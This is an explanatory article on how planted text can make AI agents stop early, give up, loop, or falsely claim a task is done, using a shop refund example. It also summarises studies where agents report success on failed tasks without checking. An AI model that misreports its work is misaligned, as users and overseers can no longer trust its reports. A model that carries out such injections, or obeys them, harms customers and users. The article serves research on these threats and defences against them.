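# Injected content that makes AI agents misjudge whether a task is finished

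## How an AI agent decides that it has finished

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can act as well as answer. The model receives a task and a set of tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. In each pass through this agent loop, it reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and decides whether to continue. In most of the common frameworks, the model's own output ends the loop. That output depends on the text the model has been given, some of which comes from emails, web pages and documents that strangers can write. An attacker who plants the right words there may get an agent to stop early, report work it never did, abandon a task it could have done, or continue long after the work is finished. These attacks target the stop decision, the point at which the agent, or the software around it, ends the loop.

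### One task, step by step

Suppose an employee of an online shop asks the shop's support agent to refund a customer for a broken kettle and confirm the refund to her. A run might go like this.

1. The agent opens the customer's email, which gives an order number and a complaint.
2. It looks up the order in the shop's database and finds the price, £40, and a payment reference.
3. It calls the payment provider's refund tool, which returns a short status message.
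4. It emails the customer to confirm the refund.
5. It writes a last message to the employee: refund made, customer told.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for such a loop. At step $t$ the model works from a context $H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$, which contains the user's task, all earlier actions and all earlier observations. It samples its next action from that context, $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$, where $\pi$ stands for the model's behavior. The action may contain text, a set of tool calls $C_t$, or both. The software executes the calls and adds the results to the context. If $C_t$ is empty, the run ends.

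That rule has no condition about a refund. Whether the model emits another tool call depends on everything in $H_t$, including the customer's email and the provider's status message.

The context also changes as a run gets longer. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the coding agent Claude Code, explains that tool outputs accumulate from turn to turn until the software replaces older history with a summary. The summary may leave out specific early instructions, such as "confirm it to her." An agent can also hand part of a job to a subagent. The subagent's final response comes back as a tool result, so its claim to have finished becomes evidence for the main agent.

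### The ways a run ends

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined where seventeen widely used agent frameworks get their signal to stop. The model generates the signal in thirteen of them, and ordinary code computes it from structured state in three. The documentation for the last one didn't make the source clear. They picked the frameworks by hand, so these counts can't be used to estimate proportions across the whole field, but they show that leaving the decision to the model is normal practice.

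The most direct method is to ask the model whether the task is complete. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026), a paper on trapping agents in endless loops, calls this explicit self-evaluation and describes it as the most common pattern. The model bases its answer on whatever is in its context, so anyone who can write into the context has some influence over the answer.

Some products use a second model, an LLM judge, to read the record of a run and decide whether it succeeded. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* documents a command of this type in Claude Code. The user states a condition, and after each turn a small, fast model reads the conversation and returns a verdict of met, not yet met, or impossible. A separate judge may well catch mistakes in the working model's reasoning. But this one calls no tools and sees only the conversation so far, so if the refund tool's status message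 was false, the judge reads the same false message.

Many frameworks treat a reply without a tool call as the end of the run, with no separate check that the task is finished. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a loop that returns its result once the model gives a final answer with no more tool work, and Anthropic's developer kit follows the same rule. GitHub's *The agent loop*, on the command-line version of its Copilot assistant, calls the surrounding software "purely mechanical" and the model "the decision-maker for when to stop." The model again bases this decision on its whole context. The signal is also ambiguous, since a reply without a tool call could be a final answer, a question to the user or a plan that the agent has yet to carry out. Wang and colleagues found that OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, sets the run's status to "finished" after any text-only reply. Its code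 defines that status as having completed the current task, even though a separate status exists for an agent that is stuck.

An explicit "done" action removes some of the ambiguity. The model has to declare the task complete by calling a dedicated tool or, in a few frameworks, writing a fixed phrase. In Copilot's unattended mode, if the loop ends without the completion call, the software inserts a message telling the model to keep working and not to make the call while errors or steps remain. This should catch an agent that simply stopped. It does little for an agent that has wrongly concluded, for example, that a refund went through, because the agent decides to make the call based on the same misreading of its context.

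An outside test changes who supplies the evidence that a task is finished. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop in which a deterministic check runs after every step, only a pass counts as success, and a run that makes no progress goes to a human. For the refund, the check could query the payment provider's ledger for a £40 refund against that order. Such a check tests a postcondition, a statement about the world that must be true if the task has succeeded. The provider controls the ledger, so the customer's emails can't alter it. But Xu and colleagues point out that outside validation works only where a task has an objectively checkable result, and Wang and colleagues note that developers have to write such rules task by task.

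A test of whether the task is finished also has to be truly independent of the agent. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) lists stopping signals that look like checks and calls them "easy to produce but weakly grounded". They include a checklist that the model has marked as approved and a second model's judgment that the answer is plausible. None of these signals has to identify the observation that supports each claim.

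Finally, a run can stop because it reaches a limit on steps or spending. The software keeps the count, so planted text can use up the allowance but cannot change the count itself. Wang and colleagues record default caps of 5 rounds in one framework, 20 in another and 500 in OpenHands, while Anthropic's kit sets no limit on turns or spending unless the developer adds one. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes how model and tool calls can repeat forever when no effective limit covers the loop. A turn limit that the user writes into Claude Code's goal condition is weaker than a cap enforced by the software, because the judging model has to work out from the conversation whether the agent has reached it.

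A cap on the number of steps limits the damage but doesn't show whether the task is finished. For example, a refund may have gone through at step 3 of a run that the cap stops at step 500.

### Goal, stop and claim

Three separate facts are easy to confuse. The first is whether the goal is met, which depends on the payment ledger and the customer's inbox. The second is whether the agent has stopped, which depends on the state of the software. The third is what the agent claims, either in text or in a status field. A success claim is a claim by the agent that the user's task is done.

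Some products distinguish between an agent stopping and an agent claiming success. Copilot's command-line tool always emits one event when the loop ends, and emits another only if the model signals that it considers the task fulfilled. Browser Use's *Response Format*, for a library that lets models operate web browsers, likewise has one field for being done and another for success. Anthropic's kit labels a run "success" when Claude "finished the task normally", as opposed to hitting a limit or an error. None of these signals records whether the task was actually completed. Under the loop's own rule, an agent that misread a declined refund and reported success in its final message would also get Anthropic's "success" label, even though no money had moved.

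| Outcome | Goal met? | Agent stops? | What it claims | In the refund task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct success | Yes | Yes | Done | The customer has her £40 and a true confirmation |
| False success | No | Yes | Done | The provider declined the refund; the agent reports it as made |
| Honest failure | No, and it cannot be | Yes | Not done | The provider no longer allows refunds on the order; the agent reports this |
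| Giving up | No, though it could be | Yes | Not done | The refund tool timed out once; the agent reports that a refund is impossible |
| Working on after the goal is met | Yes | No | Nothing yet | The customer has her money; the agent keeps checking |

A false stop occurs when the agent stops before the user's goal is met, whatever it then reports. This includes both false success and giving up. The table leaves out a rarer mismatch, in which the refund goes through but the agent reports a failure, so the employee might pay the refund twice.

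An agent can give the same final message, word for word, when a task is impossible and when it has given up on a possible one, so telling the two apart requires knowing what was possible on that machine. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports a test on 50 desktop tasks, 14 of them impossible by design, in which the agent correctly declared all 14 infeasible. In another case, the agent looked for two photo-editing programs, found neither, and declared the task infeasible, although earlier runs had completed it.

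*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates completing a task from correctly reporting the result. Agents act in simulated houses, see only what a camera would show them, and must end each episode with a report. One score records whether the goal holds in the simulator at the end. The other also requires a matching report. An agent that turns on the right lamp but then wanders until it runs out of steps gets credit only on the first score. Two models reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, but reached it and reported it correctly in 37.1% and 17.4% of episodes, respectively. Completing a task and recognizing that it is complete are evidently different abilities, and a single success rate does not distinguish them.

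### Why planted text can reach the decision

Indirect prompt injection means planting text in content that an agent will later read, to change what the agent does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows that instruction when it was supposed to assess the CV.

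In the notation of He and colleagues, the attacker can change only an observation, not the user's task, the developer's instructions or the model. The altered observation enters the context $H_{t+1}$, and the model then samples a different action from it. In the refund task, the customer's email is the obvious place to plant content, but a delivery note that she typed into the order form would also reach the agent, through the shop's database.

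Databases once had a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Developers fixed this with parameterized queries, which set the structure of the command before any user input arrives. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this solution doesn't carry over to language models because natural language lacks a grammar like SQL's, which lets a parser tell code from data. A language model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next.

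Developers tag the text an agent reads to show which parts come from the user, which from a tool and which from the model's own earlier reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal activations reflect those tags. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read the activations, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they tagged an entire conversation as the user's words. Style outweighed the tag, as the probes gave passages that resembled the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being its reasoning and 2% of being user text. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion about the source and 70% where they measured the most.

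Better training might narrow that gap. Whether it could ever close it is a theoretical question, which Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, take up. Suppose an ideal observer sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to say whether it came from a trusted source. With trusted and untrusted text equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

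$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations to 1 when the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the observer errs 1% of the time. That sounds tolerable, but it is an average over ordinary text, and an attacker is free to look for text in the region of overlap.

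The overlap between instructions and data is certain for single words, since the two share a vocabulary, but Pant and colleagues assume it for the richer representations deeper in the network. Their theorem also doesn't cover systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that leave control decisions to software outside the model. It rules out a guarantee against attacks, but doesn't show how often they work in practice. Many fail. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, all but one of the models followed a standard planted command in at most 2% of attempts.

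Pant and colleagues' list of control decisions includes refusals, permission to use tools, the routing of requests and writes to memory, but not stopping. When a run ends because the model returns no tool calls, the model has made that decision too from the shared context, which includes the customer's email.

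## Mistaken claims of success when nobody is attacking

An agent can report that a refund went through when it didn't, even if every email, page and status message it read was accurate. If researchers plant text in a task and the agent then falsely claims success, it might have made the same claim without the planted text. To measure an attack's effect, researchers therefore need a base rate, meaning how often agents falsely claim success when nobody is trying to mislead them.

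### Customer service and personal apps

The largest count comes from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which uses 9,876 runs of customer-service agents from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench. In this benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company and changes the company's database. A run succeeds only if the database ends in the state the task specifies, so the agent's own account of the run does not affect the score. The runs cover eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were current around the start of 2026.

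The agents failed 1,730 of these runs. Advani sorted the closing messages from those runs using two sets of text patterns. One set matched claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "all set". The other matched admissions of failure and handovers, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human. Advani counted a run as a false success if its message matched only the completion patterns, an honest failure if it matched only the failure patterns, and ambiguous if it matched both or neither. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs.

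Matching words is a crude test, since a message can accurately describe one step of a run that failed on another. But a person who reviewed 200 of the runs, half from each of the two main classes, agreed with the pattern-matching results 91.5% of the time.

False success made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks can check the state of the system independently of the agent, and may well object before the run ends if the problem remains. That would explain the low figure, but Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis. The 3% is only 15 runs from a single domain, which may differ from the other two in other ways.

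The share of failures that were false successes varied even more across models than across domains, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model that reasons at length before it acts. Advani read its reasoning and found that the model argued that the requested change should have worked but did not check whether it had.

The closing messages in tau2-bench need interpretation, but in AppWorld, the study's other benchmark, some agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a status field. The agents operate simulated personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping, and automated tests then check the state of the apps. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success" when they finished, and also excluded runs that ended without a status. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs (75.8%), the agent had written "success".

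This figure is weak evidence about current agents, because the AppWorld runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all from 2023 or 2024. It does show that the error isn't a product of the text patterns. The runs also suggest how it happens. The sequences most typical of false success included many calls that read data, such as looking through a payment history several times, followed by a declaration that the task was done. The share was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88.2%, and fell to 70.1% on the hardest.

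### What LLM judges made of the same runs

A company that runs such agents might hope that an LLM judge would catch the false claims. Advani tested five judges on 295 of the tau2-bench runs. Each judge gave a verdict with a level of confidence, which Advani converted into a suspicion score. The measure of how well a judge did is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one false success and one true success at random, and call the judge's suspicion scores for them $s_F$ and $s_T$. Then

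$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_F > s_T) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_F = s_T).$$

A judge that always finds the false success more suspicious scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

The highest score any judge reached with any prompt was 0.64, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would still rank about 36 pairs in 100 the wrong way round. When Advani gave Sonnet the benchmark's own specification of the task, including the expected actions, its score was no better, at 0.632.

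Sonnet scored 0.576 when the record of the run included the agent's closing message, and got its best score when Advani removed that message. Three of the judges rated runs with confident closing language as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that gap is reasonable, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. In a small follow-up test that better isolates the effect of wording, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures as confident reports of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet, acting as judges, each changed its verdict on 11 of 45 runs.

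On AppWorld, the judges had to tell false successes from honest failures using only the list of calls, with no closing message to influence them. The best score was 0.537. Sonnet scored 0.368, which fell to 0.274 when Advani also gave it the task and a hint that reading data cannot complete a task that requires a change. A score below 0.5 means the judge tends to rank false successes and honest failures in the wrong order.

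A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks not seen in training. If human reviewers checked the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge, but half of the runs they checked would be false alarms. The classifier has no access to the facts either. It learns the wording typical of false successes in one business, so a classifier trained on airline runs did considerably worse on retail runs, and vice versa.

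Four of the five judges (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) date from 2024 or early 2025. The limit of 0.65 applies to those models reading transcripts. In a robot benchmark described below, a newer judge given different evidence did far better.

### Doing a task and knowing that it is done

Tests with robots and simulated houses make it easier to compare what an agent did with what it reports, because the simulator records every object's position. Chen and colleagues, whose benchmark scores the state of the house and the agent's final report separately, found two opposite errors. GPT-5.4 ended 54.0% of its episodes with a report that contradicted the state of the house, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 69.9%. InternVL3.5-38B, an open-weight model, more often failed to report at all. It reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of those it ran out of steps without reporting it, mostly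 because it kept walking around.

Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analyzed in detail, 65% to 88% of the false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to the target nor changed anything relevant. The agent may have misjudged the scene, or it may have used the report to end the episode. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations, though the difference matters a good deal for what an attacker could achieve.

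Chen and colleagues also told the agents, after each action, whether they were too far from an object or had walked into an obstacle. The share of episodes that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed and correctly reported rose by 13 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 became more hesitant to report success. Its rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but it ran out of steps without a report more often, and its rate of correctly reported successes rose by less than one point.

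Newer models make the same kind of mistake. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had nine combinations of model and surrounding software control a simulated two-armed robot by writing code. The agent ended each attempt with a call stating whether it had succeeded, and a hidden checker then inspected the scene. In 675 attempts, agents made 74 overclaims (claiming success after failing) and 2 underclaims (claiming failure after succeeding).

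Of the 491 failed attempts, 345 ended with no claim, nearly always because the agent hit a limit on calls or time. The agent gave a verdict in the other 146 and was wrong in about half of them. The strongest system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in the coding agent Codex, was wrong much less often. It correctly reported failure in 14 of its 20 failed attempts and overclaimed in 3. Claude Opus 5, running in the benchmark's own software, overclaimed in 13 of its 38 failed attempts.

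In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, also in Codex, on 30 other robot tasks, and 70.9% of its failed episodes ended in a claim of completion, almost five times the rate in CodeActionBench. For Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, the figure was 82.1%. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks and in how a run ends. In CodeActionBench, the agent gives a true-or-false verdict in the call that ends the run, while RUIBench has one command for declaring the task done and another for giving up. Neither study tested whether this difference in how runs end explains the gap. Because the rate for one model varied so much between test setups, researchers can't apply a base rate from one benchmark to another.

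### Claiming success without looking again

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the agents could have known that they had failed. They used GPT-6 Astra as a judge, giving it the task instruction, a hint, and the last camera images the agent had received before declaring the task done, all in a new conversation. They included only the 23 tasks on which the judge could recognize success from still images. The judge identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and it confirmed more than 95% of each agent's true completions.

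The evidence of failure was usually already in the agent's context. In one episode, Codex had to set up a chain of dominoes. It mentioned in its closing note that one had fallen over, but still declared the task done. The fresh judge cited the same fallen domino as the reason the chain wouldn't work. Codex and the judge ran on the same model, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the error. The agents made most of their false claims (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex) without requesting another look at the scene.

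This judge did much better than the ones in Advani's study. It is a newer model, and it looked at pictures of the result instead of reading an account of the work. Nobody has separated the two effects, but using pictures seems important, because a judge that sees a picture of a fallen domino isn't relying on an account that may be confidently worded but wrong.

Agents that work on phones and computers also skip the final check. *DevicesWorld* (2026) tested five systems on tasks that spread across phones, desktop computers and smart-home devices. In 58.3% of failed runs, the agent declared the task complete, and in the rest it ran out of steps or time. GPT-5.5 declared the task complete in 75.0% of its failed runs. In about a fifth of those cases, it had tried to save, send or submit something and then finished without confirming that the file or message existed.

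More often, the output existed but was wrong, which accounted for 45.1% of false declarations across the five systems. The agents often confirmed that a file was there, or that a command had returned without an error, but didn't check the contents. In the refund task from the previous section, an agent making this mistake would see that the payment provider lists a refund but not notice that it is for £4 instead of £40.

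Agents sometimes wrongly report success even after checking their work. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3 failed on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, while running in the agent framework openJiuwen. In 35 of them the agent finished with a final report, and in all 35 it said it had verified every requirement. It had often tested its work at length, but the benchmark's acceptance tests were hidden, so it had to write its own, and those could be wrong in the same way as the work.

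In one of these tasks, the agent had to design a chip for a game console whose video output matched a reference frame exactly. The agent made real repairs, but a small mismatch remained. It then compared frame 40 of the chip's output with frame 60 of its own model of the console, got a difference of zero and took this as proof of a perfect match. The openJiuwen framework prompts the model to re-check every requirement before it finishes, so the agent spent seven more turns on the same comparison and again reported an exact match. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. The same model in a different framework kept repairing the chip until the mismatch was gone, and passed.

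In three of the 35 runs, the agent noticed a discrepancy but blamed something other than its own work, and each time the grader later failed the item the agent had dismissed. Li and colleagues compared some of the runs with runs of the same task in other frameworks, and the request to re-check did not decide the outcome in any of the pairs. The 35 runs come from one model in one framework, which solved only 18 of the 63 tasks, so the counts may not carry over to stronger systems. They still narrow down the cause. Re-checking helps only if the agent looks at something that could prove it wrong, which is the idea behind checks on the state of the world.

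Checks on single actions don't achieve this. A robot can grasp and place every domino correctly and still build a chain that won't fall. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of whether the robot had grasped or placed an object, and reported failures to the agent. Without these checks, 14 of 16 failed episodes ended in a completion claim. With them, 13 of 16 did, and the success rate didn't change.

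### What this gives an attacker

How common false success looks depends on whether it is measured as a share of failures or of all episodes. In one of Bai and colleagues' comparisons, Claude Code either issued one robot action at a time or wrote short programs that combined several. With single actions, it failed 38 of 90 episodes and claimed success in 27 of those failures. With programs, it failed 22 and claimed success in 19. False claims rose from 71% to 86% of failures but fell from 30% to 21% of all episodes. The table gives both percentages for each study where the published counts allow it.

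| Study and setting | Share of failed runs with a false success claim | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline and retail | 47% | 10% |
| Advani, telecom | 3% | 0.4% |
| Advani, AppWorld (models from 2023–24) | 76% of failures with an explicit claim | 41% |
| *DevicesWorld*, five systems | 58% | 52% |
| Lyu and colleagues, nine systems | 15% | 11% |
| Bai and colleagues, Claude Code | 82% | 25% |
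| Bai and colleagues, Codex | 71% | 20% |
| Li and colleagues, Kimi K3 in openJiuwen | 78% | 56% |

For an attacker, the share of all runs that end in a false claim of success is the more relevant figure, because it shows how many runs an attack could still change. An attack can add false claims only in runs where the agent would otherwise have completed the task or honestly reported failure.

The studies suggest why that might be easy. If an agent accepts a click on "send" as proof that a message was sent, an attacker has no check to defeat. Text planted where the agent will read it near the end of a task only has to be about as convincing as the weak evidence that agents already accept. The judges in Advani's study would be a poor backup, at least when the planted text leads the agent to end with a confident claim of success. A false success is also harder to notice than a crash or a refusal,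 because a customer who has been told that her refund is on its way may wait for weeks.

But none of these studies planted any text, so they don't show that such attacks work. Some of their findings suggest the attacks might fail. Codex mentioned the fallen domino but still declared success, which suggests that the evidence had little influence on its decision. Planted text is also evidence, so an agent that ignores what it sees may ignore that too. And if the agents in Chen and colleagues' houses reported success merely to end the episode, a forged confirmation would make little difference. The attack works best on an agent that pays attention to evidence but doesn't check where it came from. It could also backfire if odd text prompts the agent to check again when it otherwise wouldn't have.

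Measuring the effect of an injection requires comparing the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. If $p_0$ is the rate of false success without the injection and $p_1$ the rate with it, the effect is $p_1 - p_0$, so $p_1$ alone is not enough. The comparison also needs many runs. If $p_0$ is 10%, as in the airline and retail tasks, and researchers do 100 independent runs with the injection and 100 without, chance alone can produce a difference of 8 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 10% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need nearly 700 runs in each condition.

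## How an attack on the stop decision differs from ordinary prompt injection

An attack on the stop decision is injected content that changes when an agent stops or whether it claims success. Agents also overstate their success when there is no attack, so the attack has to be defined by comparing two runs of the same task, one with the injected content and one without it.

### A definition by paired runs

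Let $u$ be the user's task, $w$ the state of the world when the agent starts, and $x$ text that an attacker plants where the agent will read it. The clean run $R_0$ and the attacked run $R_x$ both start from $u$ and $w$, and differ only in that the agent reads $x$ during $R_x$. We describe each run by whether the goal holds at the end ($G = 1$ if it does, $0$ if not), the step at which the run ends ($T$), and what the agent claims ($C$).

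The attack succeeds if the agent meets the goal and correctly reports it in the clean run, but fails in one of two ways in the attacked run. It may stop with the goal unmet ($G_x = 0$), which is a false stop, or it may reach the goal and keep going, so that $T_x > \alpha T_0$ for some threshold $\alpha > 1$. The threshold comes from Xu and colleagues, who use it to define success for attacks that trap agents in loops. Their criterion compares only step counts, so it would also cover text that merely slows an agent down before it reaches the goal.

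In the refund task, suppose the courier who broke the kettle has to repay the shop for any refund and can add notes to the order record. The clean run takes five steps, and the customer gets her £40. The table shows what could happen if the agent believes a false note.

| What the courier's note is about | Attacked run | In the notation |
|---|---|---|
| A refund that the shop has supposedly made already | The agent skips the refund tool, confirms the refund to the customer and reports success | $G_x = 0$, $C_x$ = done |
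| A fraud investigation that doesn't exist | The agent reports that it can't refund this order | $G_x = 0$, $C_x$ = not done |
| A colleague who will supposedly take over the case | The agent ends the run after looking up the order, with no verdict | $G_x = 0$, no claim |
| Further checks that the shop supposedly requires | The agent makes the refund, then keeps checking it | $G = 1$ early on, $T_x > \alpha T_0$ |

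*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) uses pairs of this kind to study false warnings. A pair counts against the agent if it passes the clean task but fails the same task with a warning added. Because agents vary from run to run, some pairs would count against the agent even if the warnings had no effect. GPT-5.4, one of the agents tested, passed 88% of the clean tasks, so two independent runs of each task could produce a pass and then a failure in up to 0.88 × 0.12, or about 11%, of pairs. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the pairs in which the agent fails the clean task but passes the one with the warning.

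Paired runs also can't show what the attacker intended. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) sorts injections along nine dimensions, including whether the attacker means to disrupt the user's task or leave it intact. The paper labels this intention and reports the outcome separately, because a weak agent may fail at the user's task even when the injection was designed to preserve it. In one of its examples, a planted instruction has the agent send a report to the attacker instead of the user's supervisor. The supervisor gets nothing, so $G_x = 0$, but most people would call this a hijacking and worry more that the attacker got the report.

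One way to tell the two apart is to look for actions in the attacked run that have no counterpart in the clean run. The misdirected report is such an action. The courier's note about an earlier refund produces no such action, since the agent does what it would have done anyway except pay the customer.

### The argument for a separate class

The case for treating these attacks as a class of their own rests on four premises.

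1. The agent works out from its context whether to stop.
2. That context contains text that strangers can write.
3. A false statement of fact can change the decision without ordering any action.
4. The harm may be an omission, which leaves no suspicious act in the record.

If all four hold, a defense that looks for planted orders and forbidden actions could miss the attack entirely.

The least controversial premise is that the stop decision depends on context. In most of the frameworks discussed earlier, the model generates the stop signal. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defending agents against injections tailored to their context, notes that many requests leave key decisions open, such as which bill to pay, and that the agent must settle them from what it reads as it works. Whether the task is finished is another such decision. In effect, the agent forms an estimate $\hat{g}_t$ of what the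 task requires and an estimate $\hat{w}_t$ of the state of the world, and it stops once $\hat{w}_t$ satisfies $\hat{g}_t$. Planted text can distort either estimate. The premise fails where outside code tests the state of the world directly, and it is doubtful for an agent that reports success merely to end the run.

Developers can sometimes keep strangers' text away from the agent. In 12 of the 63 task pairs that Xiao tried to use, the software discarded the planted text before the agent could read it, for example because an order record had no field for free text. But an agent often needs what strangers write. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email in which someone requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. A defense that stops the email from influencing the agent will also block the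 refund when the approval is real. The shop's agent has the same problem, since it can't handle a complaint without reading it.

### Orders, forged records and plain lies

The premise about false statements needs more care, because planted text can work in several ways. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, formalize two of them. Let $I$ be the instructions from the developer and the user, $D_T$ the trusted data (such as the sender's address that an email service fills in), $D_U$ the untrusted data (such as the body of the email), and $D_A$ the attacker's text, which always arrives inside $D_U$. The symbol $\parallel$ means that one text contains the other. In an instruction injection, the model responds almost as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions:

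$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T,\, D_U \parallel D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I \parallel D_A, (D_T,\, D_U)).$$

In a data injection, it responds almost as if the text were part of the trusted data:

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T,\, D_U \parallel D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T \parallel D_A,\, D_U)).$$

After a data injection, the agent still pursues the user's task, but on false information. In one of Choi and colleagues' attacks, a coding agent merges a change to a program because an attacker forged a record of a review that never took place.

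The courier's note is an instruction injection if it orders the agent to skip the refund, and a data injection if it imitates the payment provider's status message. But the agent could also correctly recognize the note as a remark by the courier and believe it, even though the courier has a reason to lie. The result would be much the same as with a forged record.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured how much such claims influence agents, though they tested whether agents send emails, not whether they stop. They built 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair claimed that somebody had authorized the assistant to reply, for instance by citing a company policy, and the other made no appeal to authority. The user had asked only for a summary, so the agent should not have replied to any of them. The open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails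 with the claim and 49.8% of those without it, so the false claim raised the error rate by only about four percentage points. Some of the neutral emails mentioned that an automatic reply would be fine, which may have narrowed the gap.

The same researchers got a very different result when they let an automated attacker search for a context that made the forbidden action look appropriate. It succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of fixed attacks. Searching helps any attack, so the false context can't explain all of this success. Still, the two results together suggest that a well-chosen false claim may be very effective even where a stock one does little.

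One could object that "done" is also an order, since telling an agent that the refund has gone through amounts to telling it not to make one. Ye and colleagues provide some support for this. Some of the 212 templates in their data-leak tests declared in plain words that a command came from the user, and this made the model's internal representation of the command resemble that of real user text. A planted remark that the user considers the matter closed might work in the same way. But Ye and colleagues planted commands to leak a file, and did not measure how models represent a bare statement that something has happened.

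An experiment could separate the two readings by showing the agent the payment ledger, which lists no refund, after it has read the note. If the agent took the note as a fact, it should see that the note is false and make the refund, but if it took the note as an order, the ledger is irrelevant because an order can't be false. The difference matters because checking the facts might correct an agent that believes a false claim but not one that is following an attacker's instructions.

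Another objection is that false data is ordinary misinformation, and that a human clerk might believe the courier too. I think this is largely right about plain lies. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, a news report on a study of attacks on web agents, quotes the researchers' worry about "what our most powerful tools will be made to believe", a worry that covers misinformation of every kind. The comparison with a clerk is weaker for forged records. A clerk would see the courier's words in the notes box on the shop's order screen, whereas a model that receives everything as one stream of text may mistake them for the provider's.

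A false claim about progress also leaves no suspicious figure for a reader to question, unlike a wrong price that an agent copies into a report.

### Harm by omission

Of these attacks, only a false stop can consist entirely of omitted actions. An agent that can't stop leaves a long record of unnecessary actions. A false success in the refund task includes an untrue email to the customer, although the user asked for an email, so a monitor would expect to see one.

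An omission can also be detected. Anyone who knows that the task requires a call to the refund tool can see that the call is missing. Chang and colleagues count removing an action as a change to the agent's choice of tools, just as they count adding one. They consider an injection hardest to notice when it changes only the content of an action and leaves the user's task complete, because it then passes checks on both the actions and the result. A false stop fails a check on the result, if someone runs one. The premise should therefore be narrower. An omission can escape defenses that judge each action the agent takes, but how often it does depends on the defense.

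### Only indirect prompt injection with another goal?

Researchers who study these attacks place them within indirect prompt injection. Xu and colleagues describe their setting as the standard one, Xiao calls the false warnings "an instance of indirect prompt injection", and Choi and colleagues present data injection as a new category within it. The taxonomy of attacks on AI from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, already covered some of the same goals. Under indirect prompt injection, it lists attacks on availability, including planted text that makes a model loop and planted text that tells a model it may not use certain tools. The first corresponds closely to an agent that can't stop, and the second to an agent that gives up.

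This objection refutes any claim that attacks on the stop decision are a separate kind of attack from indirect prompt injection, because the attacker uses the same route and has the same powers. Whether these attacks deserve their own category within indirect prompt injection remains an open question.

Chang and colleagues add a distinction to their taxonomy only if it captures something the existing dimensions can't fully express and makes a material difference to which defenses work. The existing dimensions describe a false stop fairly well, as an injection that stays on the user's topic, changes the choice of tools and disrupts the task. But that description also fits an injection that replaces one payment with another, because the taxonomy doesn't separate removing an action from adding or replacing one. An attack that keeps an agent running after it reaches the goal is classed as preserving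 the task, not disrupting it. The attacks in the table above therefore fall into more than one category of the taxonomy.

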